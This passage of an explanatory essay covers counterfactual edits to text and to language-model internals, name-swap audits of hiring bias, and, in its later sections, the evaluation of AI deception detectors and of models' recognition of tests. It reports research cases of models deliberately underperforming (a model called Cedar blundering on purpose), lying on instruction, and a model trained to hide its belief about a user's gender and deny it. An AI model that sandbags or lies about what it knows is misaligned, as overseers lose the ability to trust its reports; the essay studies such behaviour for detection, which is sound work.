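These scores look better than they are, because a method that changed nothing would still score about 50. It would preserve every other attribute but never change the target. The sparse autoencoder, which learns its features without being told which attributes matter, did no better. Huang and colleagues trained a fairly small one, with 16,384 features, and a larger one might separate the attributes better.

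Some attributes seem inseparable in this model. Every supervised method had trouble changing a city's country without also changing its language, or its latitude without also changing its longitude. When the search's only goal was to change the continent, the replacement also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Adding the second goal, to preserve the other attributes, mostly fixed this.

The benchmark counts that as an improvement, but whether it is one depends on the question. If Paris were in Asia, its time zone would be different, so someone interested in the total effect would want the time zone to change. A perfect score requires the model to place Paris in both Asia and France, which is inconsistent in the same way as a review in which diners find the lobster inedible and order another.

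### Regenerating a sentence with the same luck

Other interventions aim to change how a model writes. Their side effects are hard to see by comparing outputs, because a model that samples its words at random can produce two different texts even without an intervention. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* by using the same random numbers before and after the intervention.

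Ravfogel and colleagues describe the choice of each word in two steps. The model gives every candidate word a score, then a random number is added to each score and the word with the highest total is chosen. Suppose "good" scores 2.0 and "bad" scores 1.0, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.8. "Good" is chosen, by 2.1 to 1.8. If an intervention changes the scores to 1.5 and 1.2 and the random numbers stay the same, "bad" is chosen, by 2.0 to 1.6. When the random numbers come from a *Gumbel distribution*, this procedure picks each word with exactly the probability the model assigns it. For a sentence that already exists, they draw random numbers that would have produced it, then reuse those numbers to generate the sentence again with the altered model.

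They tested several interventions on GPT2-XL and Llama 3. One method, MEMIT, adjusts a model's weights to change a single fact, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Two others steer the model's representation towards honesty or a different gender. For each intervention, they took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue them, and then regenerated the continuations with the altered model. Almost none of these sentences were related to the intervention, so a precise intervention would have left nearly all of them unchanged.

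MEMIT was the most precise, but even its regenerated texts differed from the originals by 10% to 15%, measured by the edits needed to turn one into the other. Steering changed unrelated sentences more than MEMIT did. This fits the earlier example, where steering a feature for insults also changed a reply's position on leaf blowers. The measure can exaggerate a small disturbance, because one different word early in a sentence affects every word after it.

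The intervention was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, but when it was applied to 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris, only 54.6% of the regenerated sentences put it in Rome. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from a Frenchman to a pope, and the founding date moved back two centuries. Ravfogel and colleagues say such changes may be side effects of the intervention or may reflect what the model associates with Rome. A museum in Rome could plausibly have had a different founder, so some of these changes may be mediators.

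Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, disputes that reusing the random numbers reveals what a model would have written. He argues that the method matches neither how a language model runs nor how its makers intended it to work. The model runs on a computer whose "random" numbers may depend on details such as the time of day, and the method replaces that process with another. The model's makers intended it to produce each word with a certain probability, with no hidden number determining the choice.

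Suppose a model answers "yes" to one prompt 30% of the time and to a second prompt 60% of the time, and it has just answered "yes" to the first. If we reuse the noise behind that answer to work out what the model would have said to the second prompt, the result depends on the type of noise. Gumbel noise guarantees a "yes", but another type with the same probabilities guarantees a "no". Beckers argues that the model would have said "yes" with a probability of 60%, so one can simply run it on the second prompt. He proves that this is correct if the model is truly random and the prompts differ. Reusing the noise favours outputs close to the original, which he considers useful for some purposes but unhelpful for finding small changes in a prompt that make a large difference.

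His proof covers only changed prompts, and he leaves changed models, which Ravfogel and colleagues study, to future work. The objection also matters less for average effects, since both approaches give the same probabilities for the altered model's output. Reusing the noise is clearly better for detecting side effects, because an intervention that changes nothing leaves every sentence identical, whereas a fresh run would change most of them anyway. But the 10% to 15% figure depends on the kind of noise used.

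### A changed model in an unfamiliar state

An internal edit changes the model instead of the text, so its result describes a changed model. *CausaLM* even compares two separately trained classifiers. In the biography experiment, erasing gender seemed to remove either more than half of the inequality or only a fifth of it, depending on whether the classifier had been retrained.

Internal edits can still show that part of the representation influences the output. The experiment with English verbs is good evidence of this, because changing one direction changed the model's preference in the predicted way. Inferring how the model would respond to a real review of a bad meal is harder. That requires a comparison with edited texts, and on *CEBaB*, INLP and LEACE mostly predicted the effects of human edits less accurately than the best of the other methods. Internal edits also require access to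 the model's internals, and companies rarely give outsiders that access.

The altered representation may also be one that no text would produce. After LEACE, a review that praised only the service had a service value of 1.25, although real reviews have only 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues point out that most conceivable interventions set values that no input produces, so they copy values from another sentence. Each part is then realistic, but the combination may not be, as with a Paris that is in both France and Asia. The model never processed such a state in training, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. A reader can notice that the diners in an edited review ordered a second inedible lobster, but nobody can see a similar contradiction by looking at the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama 2's internal states.

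## Can race, gender or class be varied alone in a text?

The best-known single-concept edit comes from studies of hiring discrimination, which predate language models. Researchers send employers job applications that differ in little except the applicant's name. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers in 2001 and 2002, using 4,870 invented résumés. They sent most employers two strong résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones and the other a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The same résumé therefore went out sometimes with one kind of name and sometimes with the other. This gave the rest of the text the same distribution in both groups, which is necessary to isolate the effect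 of the name.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so having a white-sounding name had roughly the same effect as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for white-sounding names but only 0.51 points for Black-sounding names, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

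Auditors of language models have adopted this design. They put different names on the same résumé and ask the model whether to interview the applicant. An employer might notice receiving the same résumé twice, but a model processes each application separately, so auditors can compare texts that are identical except for the name. However, a name can convey more than race or gender.

### What else a name conveys

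Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers were reacting to social class. In Massachusetts, 83.9% of white girls and 70.2% of Black girls born between 1970 and 1986 had a mother who had finished high school. Among those with the first names used in the experiment, the figures were 91.7% and 61.0%. Choosing distinctive names had therefore more than doubled the gap in mothers' education, from 14 percentage points to 31.

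They argued that class didn't explain the result. If it did, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than other names of the same race and gender. In all four groups the correlation was negative, though never strong enough to rule out chance. A better address also didn't help Black applicants more than white ones, though it might have been expected to if it corrected a bad impression of their background.

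These are sensible checks, but the first uses the mothers' actual education, which employers could only guess at. Each name also appeared on few résumés. "Brad" got callbacks 15.9% of the time and "Rasheed" 3.0%, but with about 70 résumés each, that is a difference between 11 callbacks and 2. "Ebony" (9.6%) did better than "Emily" (7.9%), so a study of only those two names could have reported the opposite of the main finding.

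Later surveys asked people directly what they infer from names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) collected guesses from 11,530 respondents about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents expected people with Black names to have less education and lower incomes than people with white names, and they placed people with Hispanic names lower still. Even when a short description gave the person a high-school diploma or a state university degree, respondents assigned a lower social class to Black names than to white names. An Ivy League degree made the gap much smaller but didn't close it.

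Besides signaling class, names also change guesses about whether someone is a migrant, as *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021) reports. In its audit of US state legislators, names that suggested low status were associated with different reply rates even within a racial group. Crabtree and colleagues cite other experiments in which class signals did not change how people behaved, so the size of the problem probably depends on who is reading and why. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) describes a database that rates 336 first names on 26 characteristics, and the ratings vary widely among names of the same race and gender.

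Choosing Black and white names that suggest the same class is an obvious remedy, but it can weaken the signal of race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names. He took the names, including DaQuan and Jabari, from New York birth records. About 92% of boys with each of these two names have Black mothers, but only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers have any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris' mothers.

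Respondents recognised Black names given by the least-educated mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those given by the most-educated mothers. An auditor who avoids names that suggest poverty may therefore choose names that many readers associate with the wrong race or with no particular race.

### Readers fill in the background

The same problem occurs whenever an edit gives a reader new information. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain it with studies of whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. Someone who reads that an imaginary country is a democracy will also tend to assume that it is richer, more Christian and friendlier with the United States than a dictatorship would be. *Information equivalence* is the condition that the two versions of a text leave readers with the same beliefs about the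 background:

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Z is the version someone reads, and B is the reader's beliefs about background features, meaning features that the target concept would not affect in the real world. If the condition fails, the difference in responses may have little to do with the target concept, even if the researcher assigned the versions at random.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the condition by asking 3,080 Americans what the imaginary country had been like ten years earlier. When the description was short, the word "democracy" changed the average answer to all ten questions, including those about religion and oil reserves. Specifying the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those subjects and closely related ones, but not on the others. A story in which an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy worked much better. In one version the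 president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the bullet hits the president's shoulder and the democracy survives. Because luck decides the outcome, readers have little reason to infer anything else about the country from it.

Dafoe and colleagues found it hard to imagine such a story for race, because no process assigns a person's race by luck and leaves their background unchanged, so they could only add details. In a replication of a study about welfare applicants called Emily or Latoya, adding a rating of the applicant's quality as a worker reduced most of the differences in what respondents assumed about her. But differences remained in whether they thought she had grown up poor or would soon have another child.

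A language model's training text contains many of the same associations, so the model may well make similar inferences. An auditor can ask it to guess each applicant's upbringing, just as Dafoe and colleagues asked their respondents about the country. But the answer wouldn't prove that the model made the same guess when screening résumés, or that the guess affected its decision. Crabtree and colleagues give a similar warning about hiring managers, who aren't asked to think about an applicant's class.

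Whether these inferences spoil the edit is also debatable. If believing that an applicant is Black leads a reader to assume she is poor, the assumption is a mediator, and the total effect of perceived race includes it. If the reader would associate the name "Latonya" with poverty whatever the person's race, the assumption is an off-target change. Crabtree and colleagues describe researchers who take the first view as seeing a "feature" and those who take the second as seeing a "bug". They add that matching names by class also assumes that perceptions of race don't cause perceptions of class. Giving every applicant an Ivy League degree doesn't avoid the choice either, because the audit then applies only to applicants with such degrees.

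### Is there a race or sex to vary by itself?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that no cue could do what the standard account requires, so the difficulty goes beyond finding the right one. They discuss graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The difference disappeared within individual departments, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

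Pearl's analysis of the case has two equations:

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

To find the direct effect of sex, we imagine that everyone applies to the mathematics department, then change only the sex stated on the form. This requires *modularity*, the ability to intervene on one of these relations without changing the other.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that modularity presupposes a bare trait, "sex-on-its-own", which exists first and then causes social facts such as who applies to which department. They think many of these supposed effects are part of what being a woman means in a society, or "constitutive features of sex as a social status". Without that social meaning, only a physical difference remains. Treating someone worse because of a physical difference might be irrational or mean, but it would not be the distinctive wrong of sex discrimination. They believe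 most interpretations of audit studies contain the same mistake.

This resembles the earlier objection about totals and their parts, except that people disagree about what makes up a race or a sex.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to a job application. If someone changes an applicant from Black to white but keeps the name Jamal, or a degree from Howard University, which is historically Black, the name and the degree no longer carry the same social meaning. Keeping "everything else the same" can therefore mean keeping the same words or the same meaning, and an editor may be unable to do both.

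Several philosophers and social scientists have replied by replacing race with something easier to change. As Mossé and colleagues summarise them, Greiner and Rubin (2011) study race as other people perceive it, while Weinberger (2022) studies the effect of signals of race. Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a bundle of parts and count worse treatment caused by any of those parts as discrimination.

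Mossé and colleagues are not satisfied with these replies, because they want to say that race itself can cause worse treatment. They compare race to the colour red. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red can only be shown red in a particular shade, such as crimson, but it still pecks because the object is red, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Similarly, they say, one changes race by changing some of the social and natural features that make it up. The auditor has to state which features those are, and others can dispute the list.

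If a model interviews fewer applicants when their names sound Black, each view supports a somewhat different conclusion:

| View | What an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|
| Greiner and Rubin | Perceived race lowers the interview rate, provided that the names change no other relevant belief |
| Weinberger | A signal of race lowers the interview rate |
| Sen and Wasow | One part of race lowers the interview rate, and the other parts need tests of their own |
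| Mossé and colleagues | Race lowers the interview rate, given a stated list of the features that make it up |
| Hu and Kohler-Hausmann | The names matter to the model, but calling this discrimination requires an account of what they mean socially and why acting on that meaning is wrong |

Under any of these views, a program can still replace "Jamal" with "Greg", and we can measure whether the interview rate changes. The constitutive argument is most useful when the rate doesn't change. A model that ignores names but marks down graduates of Howard University would pass an audit that swaps only the names. Sen and Wasow could say that the audit tested one part of race and missed another. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, holding the university fixed removed some of what the audit was supposed to study.

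Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's position creates a problem, however. If going to a particular university is part of race, then a model that uses education at all may be using race, and editing the text can't show whether that use is legitimate. They accept that answering this question requires a moral argument.

### When the swap changes what the sentence means

Audits of hiring models usually assume that the correct decision is the same before and after the edit, but for some texts it changes. For example, a filter that removes toxic comments should give "My neighbour is gay" and "My neighbour is straight" the same score, because both are harmless. But "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so the filter should score them differently.

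Garg, Perot and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*. They are more likely when the original comment is toxic, because insults often rely on stereotypes about one group. Requiring equal scores only for non-toxic comments can reduce the problem, but it leaves out toxic comments, where an auditor might also want to know whether the filter protects some groups better than others.

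Medicine has asymmetric cases too. Sudden pain in the lower abdomen could be due to an ectopic pregnancy in a young woman but not in a young man, so a model should sometimes change its diagnosis when the patient's sex changes. An auditor using the exam questions that Yang and colleagues edited would therefore have to decide which changed answers were medically justified.

Dialect can signal race through grammar, vocabulary and sometimes spelling, so a program can't change it by swapping a single word. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models of that time texts in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard American English. The texts didn't mention race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict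 them in imaginary trials.

It is hard to write two versions in different dialects that mean the same thing. In African American English, "he be working late" means that he regularly works late. Changing it to "he is working late" turns a habit into something happening now, a difference that might matter to an employer. The dialect can also suggest a region, a social class or an informal situation. Comparing it with informal standard English, or with another dialect that people look down on, would help separate some of these associations, but they are part of what listeners react to when they discriminate against the dialect. The constitutive argument is therefore stronger here than for names.

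### A realistic employer changes the result

Even with a fixed set of names, the measured effect can depend on the rest of the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) starts from two earlier tests of hiring decisions in which models seemed fair as long as the prompt told them not to discriminate. One test used real résumés from people in information technology, and Karvonen and Marks kept 111 of them. They varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and averaged the results over four instructions against bias.

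With a simple prompt, they also found almost no difference in interview rates. Then they added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. When the prompt described Meta, the gap in interview rates rose from 2% to 11% for Mistral Small, an open model, and was between 6% and 9% for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were leading commercial models at the time. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

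The pattern was hard to predict. The racial gap in the commercial models disappeared when they had to write a short explanation before deciding. It came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. The gap was about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds from Meta's description of its culture. Those phrases might have led the models to favour minorities.

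The models' explanations didn't reveal why their decisions changed. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its written reasoning for them never mentioned race or gender.

A general sensitivity to wording is a less likely explanation here than it was for the medical questions. Yang and colleagues counted every changed answer, so a model that switched answers at random would have seemed to respond to gender. Karvonen and Marks compared interview rates, in which random switches in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Class associations don't cancel out, because they differ systematically between the groups of names. But if the names made Black applicants seem poorer, class could explain the gap only if the models preferred poorer applicants. They might, for instance if a good résumé seems more impressive from someone who had a harder start. If the models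 preferred richer applicants, the effect of race itself would be larger than the measured gap.

Other audits have found smaller gaps. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues (2025) that found differences of only 1% to 2% with prompts that included job descriptions and locations. Karvonen and Marks's own prompts were not fully realistic either, since they mostly left out job descriptions, which a real employer would nearly always have. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in these studies. Even with newer models, a result from one prompt probably can't be assumed to hold for another.

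### A different cue for the same group

Karvonen and Marks also signalled race through the applicant's affiliations. Bertrand and Mullainathan had used names instead because they thought that membership of a minority organisation would convey more than race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added a line saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mainly white. They chose colleges of roughly similar standing in the same two cities.

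Several open models again favoured the applicants with the Black-associated affiliation. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the affiliation could also suggest a different level of prestige or a different academic focus. Their best evidence that race was involved comes from editing the models' internal representations. Using a separate set of artificial texts, they found the direction in each model that separated Black from white applicants. They then moved every representation to the midpoint along that direction, and along a similar one for gender. This removed most of the gap between the colleges, even though they had not used colleges to find the direction.

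So names and colleges probably affect these models through a common factor. That factor may not be race alone, because the direction may also capture assumptions about class that the model associates with race.

Testing several cues also checks the comparison between race and the colour red. The strict version of Mossé and colleagues' account requires every change that counts as a change of race to have the same effect, just as every shade of red makes the bird peck. They allow a looser version in which nearly all the effects are close to the average. If names, colleges and dialect changed a model's decisions by similar amounts, it would make sense to report a single effect of race. If one of them had no effect or the opposite effect, an average would hide that. The two cues in the hiring experiment had effects in the same direction, which is encouraging but not enough to pass this test.

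Gaddis describes three audits of human employers that reached quite different conclusions about racial discrimination, although they were carried out at about the same time and in many of the same cities. All three compared degrees from for-profit and other colleges for Black and white applicants. The audit that found no discrimination had signalled race by combining common or white first names with Black last names. In Gaddis's own survey, respondents took a person with a white first name and a Black last name to be white 67.9% of the time. If employers read the names the same way, they took many of the supposedly Black applicants to be white.

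## Can signs of deception or of testing be varied alone?

A name is part of a résumé's text, but nothing in a review's text makes it a lie. "The lobster was excellent" is honest if the diner loved the lobster, but a lie if the diner hated it and wants to help a friend who owns the restaurant.

A *lie* is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Deception is broader. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. That definition excludes honest mistakes but can include true statements. For example, someone who has eaten at a restaurant once might write "I have never had a bad meal here" to sound like a regular. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably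 deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

Deception is therefore a relation between a text and what its author believes and intends. An editor who wants to make an honest review deceptive has to change something else:

- The situation: the review still praises the lobster, but the diner now hated it.
- The words: the diner still loved the lobster, but the review now calls it inedible.
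- Both: somebody who has never visited the restaurant writes a new review for money.

If we consider only the diner's opinion and the review's verdict, there are four combinations:

| The diner thinks the lobster was | The review says it was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Honest |
| Good | Bad | Lie |
| Bad | Good | Lie |
| Bad | Bad | Honest |

Eisenstein's pizza sentences had the same structure. Changing only the opinion or only the verdict always turns an honest review into a lie or a lie into an honest review, so no edit can change the honesty while keeping both the same. But in a collection with equal numbers of all four combinations of opinion and verdict, the lies and the honest reviews contain the same mix of opinions and the same mix of verdicts, so neither can explain an average difference between the two groups.

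A model that reads a restaurant review receives only the words, so its input stays the same if the diner's opinion changes but the words don't. A researcher can therefore measure how the model responds to signs of deception, such as a vague description of the meal, but not how it responds to deception itself. When the model makes the statement, its internal state may contain some record of what it treats as true. The researcher then has to find out what the model treats as true and why its statement differs.

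### Fake hotel reviews

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, changed the writer's situation and the words together. They took 400 five-star reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and treated them as honest. Then they paid 400 crowdworkers a dollar each to write a positive review of one of the same hotels, asking them to imagine that they worked in its marketing department and that their boss wanted a convincing fake. The two sets of reviews had similar lengths.

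A classifier that used word sequences and psychological categories of words was right almost 90% of the time. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time.

The classifier found consistent differences, but they may have little to do with lying. All the fake reviews came from American crowdworkers, who had the hotel's website to work from and spent eight minutes on average, while all the honest ones came from TripAdvisor users who had posted there before. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) describes the same split between the sources. Neither group wrote both kinds of review, so overlap fails completely, and a classifier that only recognised crowdworkers could have done just as well.

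Of the two reviews that Ott and colleagues print as examples, the fake one mentions a husband and an anniversary, puts "BEAUTIFUL" in capitals and uses several double exclamation marks. The honest one does none of this. But plenty of people who really stay in hotels write like the fake reviewer.

Ott and colleagues also found that the fake reviews resembled imaginative writing and the honest ones informative writing. Their results fit earlier evidence that liars have trouble with spatial details. These are more plausible signs of deception, but they could equally be signs that the writer never saw the room. A guest who stayed at the hotel but lies about the staff being rude still knows how small the bathroom was. Ott and colleagues connect their findings to a debate about whether deception has universal signs or the signs depend on the context and the motive, and the bathroom example favours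 the second view.

The sentiment of a review can also affect how often people recognise deception. *Deception detection in text* (2021) describes how the collection later grew to include negative reviews, again with fakes from crowdworkers and honest reviews from travel sites. People recognised deception in 61% of the cases when the reviews were negative and 57% when they were positive. The difference is small, and the fake and honest reviews still came from different sources.

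### Asking a model to lie

Language models seem to offer a way around this problem, since the same model can produce both honest and dishonest statements. Researchers can then train a probe to distinguish the model's internal representations of the two.

Early probes tried to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two such methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on plain statements did badly on statements containing "not". Adding "not" reverses whether a statement is true and changes little else, so it comes close to varying truth alone. The failure suggests that the probes had learned something that correlated with truth in their training examples but not in negated sentences.

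Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of prompts that contrast honesty with dishonesty. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used a similar method, each prompt asks the model to play an honest or a dishonest character talking about the world, and then adds a true or false statement.

Two prompts that ask a model to play an honest character and a dishonest one can share a topic, but they differ in more than deception. Only one asks for dishonesty, so a probe can separate them by detecting the request. The dishonest character also requires more acting, because the honest one is close to how an assistant normally behaves. Falsehood changes too if the dishonest character makes false statements and the honest one makes true statements. Giving both characters the same statement keeps falsehood fixed, but then the supposed liar sometimes tells the truth.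 In all of these versions, the model has no reason of its own to mislead anyone.

A probe trained this way can still be useful. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, investigators had to find models that deliberately performed below their ability. The probes gave one such model, Cedar, clearly raised deception scores on many tests, and were arguably the team's most successful method in that phase. But in games of noughts and crosses, the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. If the probes had been responding to each act of deception, the blunders should have scored higher, so they may have been detecting a more general state of the model.

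Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging an answer, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. This is still far better than guessing, but it only covers the kinds of deception included in the test.

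### What counts as an example of deception?

Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to building a deception detector is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive. They describe three problems, each involving an edit that changes more than it should.

Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door may fool its owner into thinking it needs to go out, but it may simply have learned that whining leads to playing in the garden. One could test this by watching whether the dog gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have no aim of making Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the model's circumstances and its beliefs about them, and observing how its behaviour changes. The problem is then partly circular, because researchers need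 labelled examples to test whether a detector responds to deception alone, but to label those examples they first need edits that change only the model's beliefs.

The second problem is that a false statement may be role-play rather than deception. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents after a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the documents were safe, but it also wrote "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". The benchmark would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model intended to deceive, because it seems to have treated the request as an exercise in writing fiction.

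A more ordinary setting doesn't necessarily help. In a widely used test, a model plays a trading program called Alpha, gets a tip it isn't allowed to use and later has to answer its boss's questions about the trade. The model may be trying to deceive its boss or playing a character who is.

The third problem is that a prompt meant to make a model lie can change what it believes instead. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, which looked like a lie. But it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, even when they told it that it could stop role-playing. After the MASK scenarios, the same request almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself.

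*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by testing only for lies, whatever the intention behind them. It contains answers from several open models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In one of the benchmark's settings, as described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), an answer is a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. Cooney and colleagues report that two leading kinds of detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) near the chance level of 0.5 in many of the benchmark's settings.

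Such a low score could mean that the detectors are poor or that the labels are wrong. One part of the benchmark asks a question about viruses and warns that a correct answer will help someone build a biological weapon. Models that would normally know the answer sometimes give a wrong one. With an early version of this prompt, Gemma gave a wrong letter and immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which someone who wants to deceive doesn't usually do. Smith and colleagues think Gemma may have been combining a refusal with the instruction to reply with a single letter. Cooney and colleagues also found errors in the labels for this kind of question.

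### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on lies that models told on request and on lies that models had learned to tell in training. For the first kind, they chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly when not asked to lie. They asked each question once with a prompt encouraging honesty and once with a prompt encouraging lying. The 64 prompts of each type used pressure, role-play or direct instructions, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a single phrase.

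However, the honest answers in this test are correct and the lies are incorrect, as in the first two rows of the lobster table, so a detector of incorrect answers would do as well as a detector of lies. Adding questions on which the model is sincerely mistaken would help to separate the two, because its honest answers to those questions would be incorrect.

For the second kind of lie, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One of them treats every user as a woman. When it translated a user's sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form "allée". When a user asked whether it knew their gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it. It then answered that it had no such information.

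This comes close to changing the belief behind a sentence without changing the sentence, since the model could have given the same answer honestly before this training. The test also includes questions about things the model doesn't know, such as the user's hair colour. Its honest answers to these can have almost the same wording. But the questions differ in topic, so a detector that responded to any mention of gender could seem to detect lies. Asking the model from before this training about gender would keep the topic the same but change the model.

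Three of the detectors used the models' internal states or the probabilities of their words. Their median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies told on request, but 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the trained lies. We would expect this drop if the detectors had partly learned to recognise prompts that encourage lying. It doesn't prove that they had, because training may also produce lies that a model represents differently.

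A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues say this score is partly an artefact, because they had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs. They also note that confirming a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore only include lies that somebody can already detect in at least one setting. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, which seems right. The detectors may still be useful as one source of evidence among several.

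### A test, or something that looks like one?

Whether a model is being tested also depends on facts outside the text. "How long should I boil a lobster?" could come from a cook or from a researcher measuring how well a model answers cooking questions. If the model receives exactly the same input in both cases, its response can't depend on who asked. An editor can only vary *test cues*, the features of a text that suggest a test.

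Signs that a scenario is a test are hard to change by themselves. Suppose a researcher uses a two-sentence scenario to study whether a model would report fraud at work. To make it more realistic, the researcher adds a company name, twenty emails and a list of pensioners who lost their savings. The new version looks less like a test, but it is also much longer and more detailed, and the fraud now has identifiable victims. If the model reports the fraud more often, any of those changes could be the reason. The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks are ambiguous in the same way. Adding details about the employer increased the gap in interview rates, perhaps because the prompt looked less like a test of bias, or perhaps because of the content of those details.

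Deception and testing are also entangled. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of a prompt's writer. It very often guessed AI researcher for MASK prompts, but seldom for prompts from real users. A detector that compares lies told in response to such test prompts with honest answers from ordinary conversations may therefore be detecting signs of a test.

Measuring *test awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, is similarly difficult. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best models scored about 0.83 and people about 0.92, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). This score is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript looks more like a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models can therefore recognise some differences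 between the transcripts, but they may do so either by working out the purpose of a conversation or just by knowing that tests tend to contain multiple-choice questions.

Devbunova examined this with a probe on a small Llama model. The ordinary way to train such a probe is to contrast questions from standard exams for models with questions that users have asked a chatbot. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups, because the exam questions were typically more than twice as long. Then DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable user questions in an exam format, for instance with four possible answers. For an informal kind of test, Devbunova used the opening lines of conversations from a dataset that tests reasoning about dialogue. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests:

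| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' questions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' questions in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe had evidently learned to recognise the exam format. A formal, academic tone without that format had almost no effect on it. The experiment also shows that a rewriter can hide an effect by accidentally changing something else. Some of DeepSeek's first rewrites included parts of an answer, and the ordinary probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, it classified 94% to 95% of them as tests.

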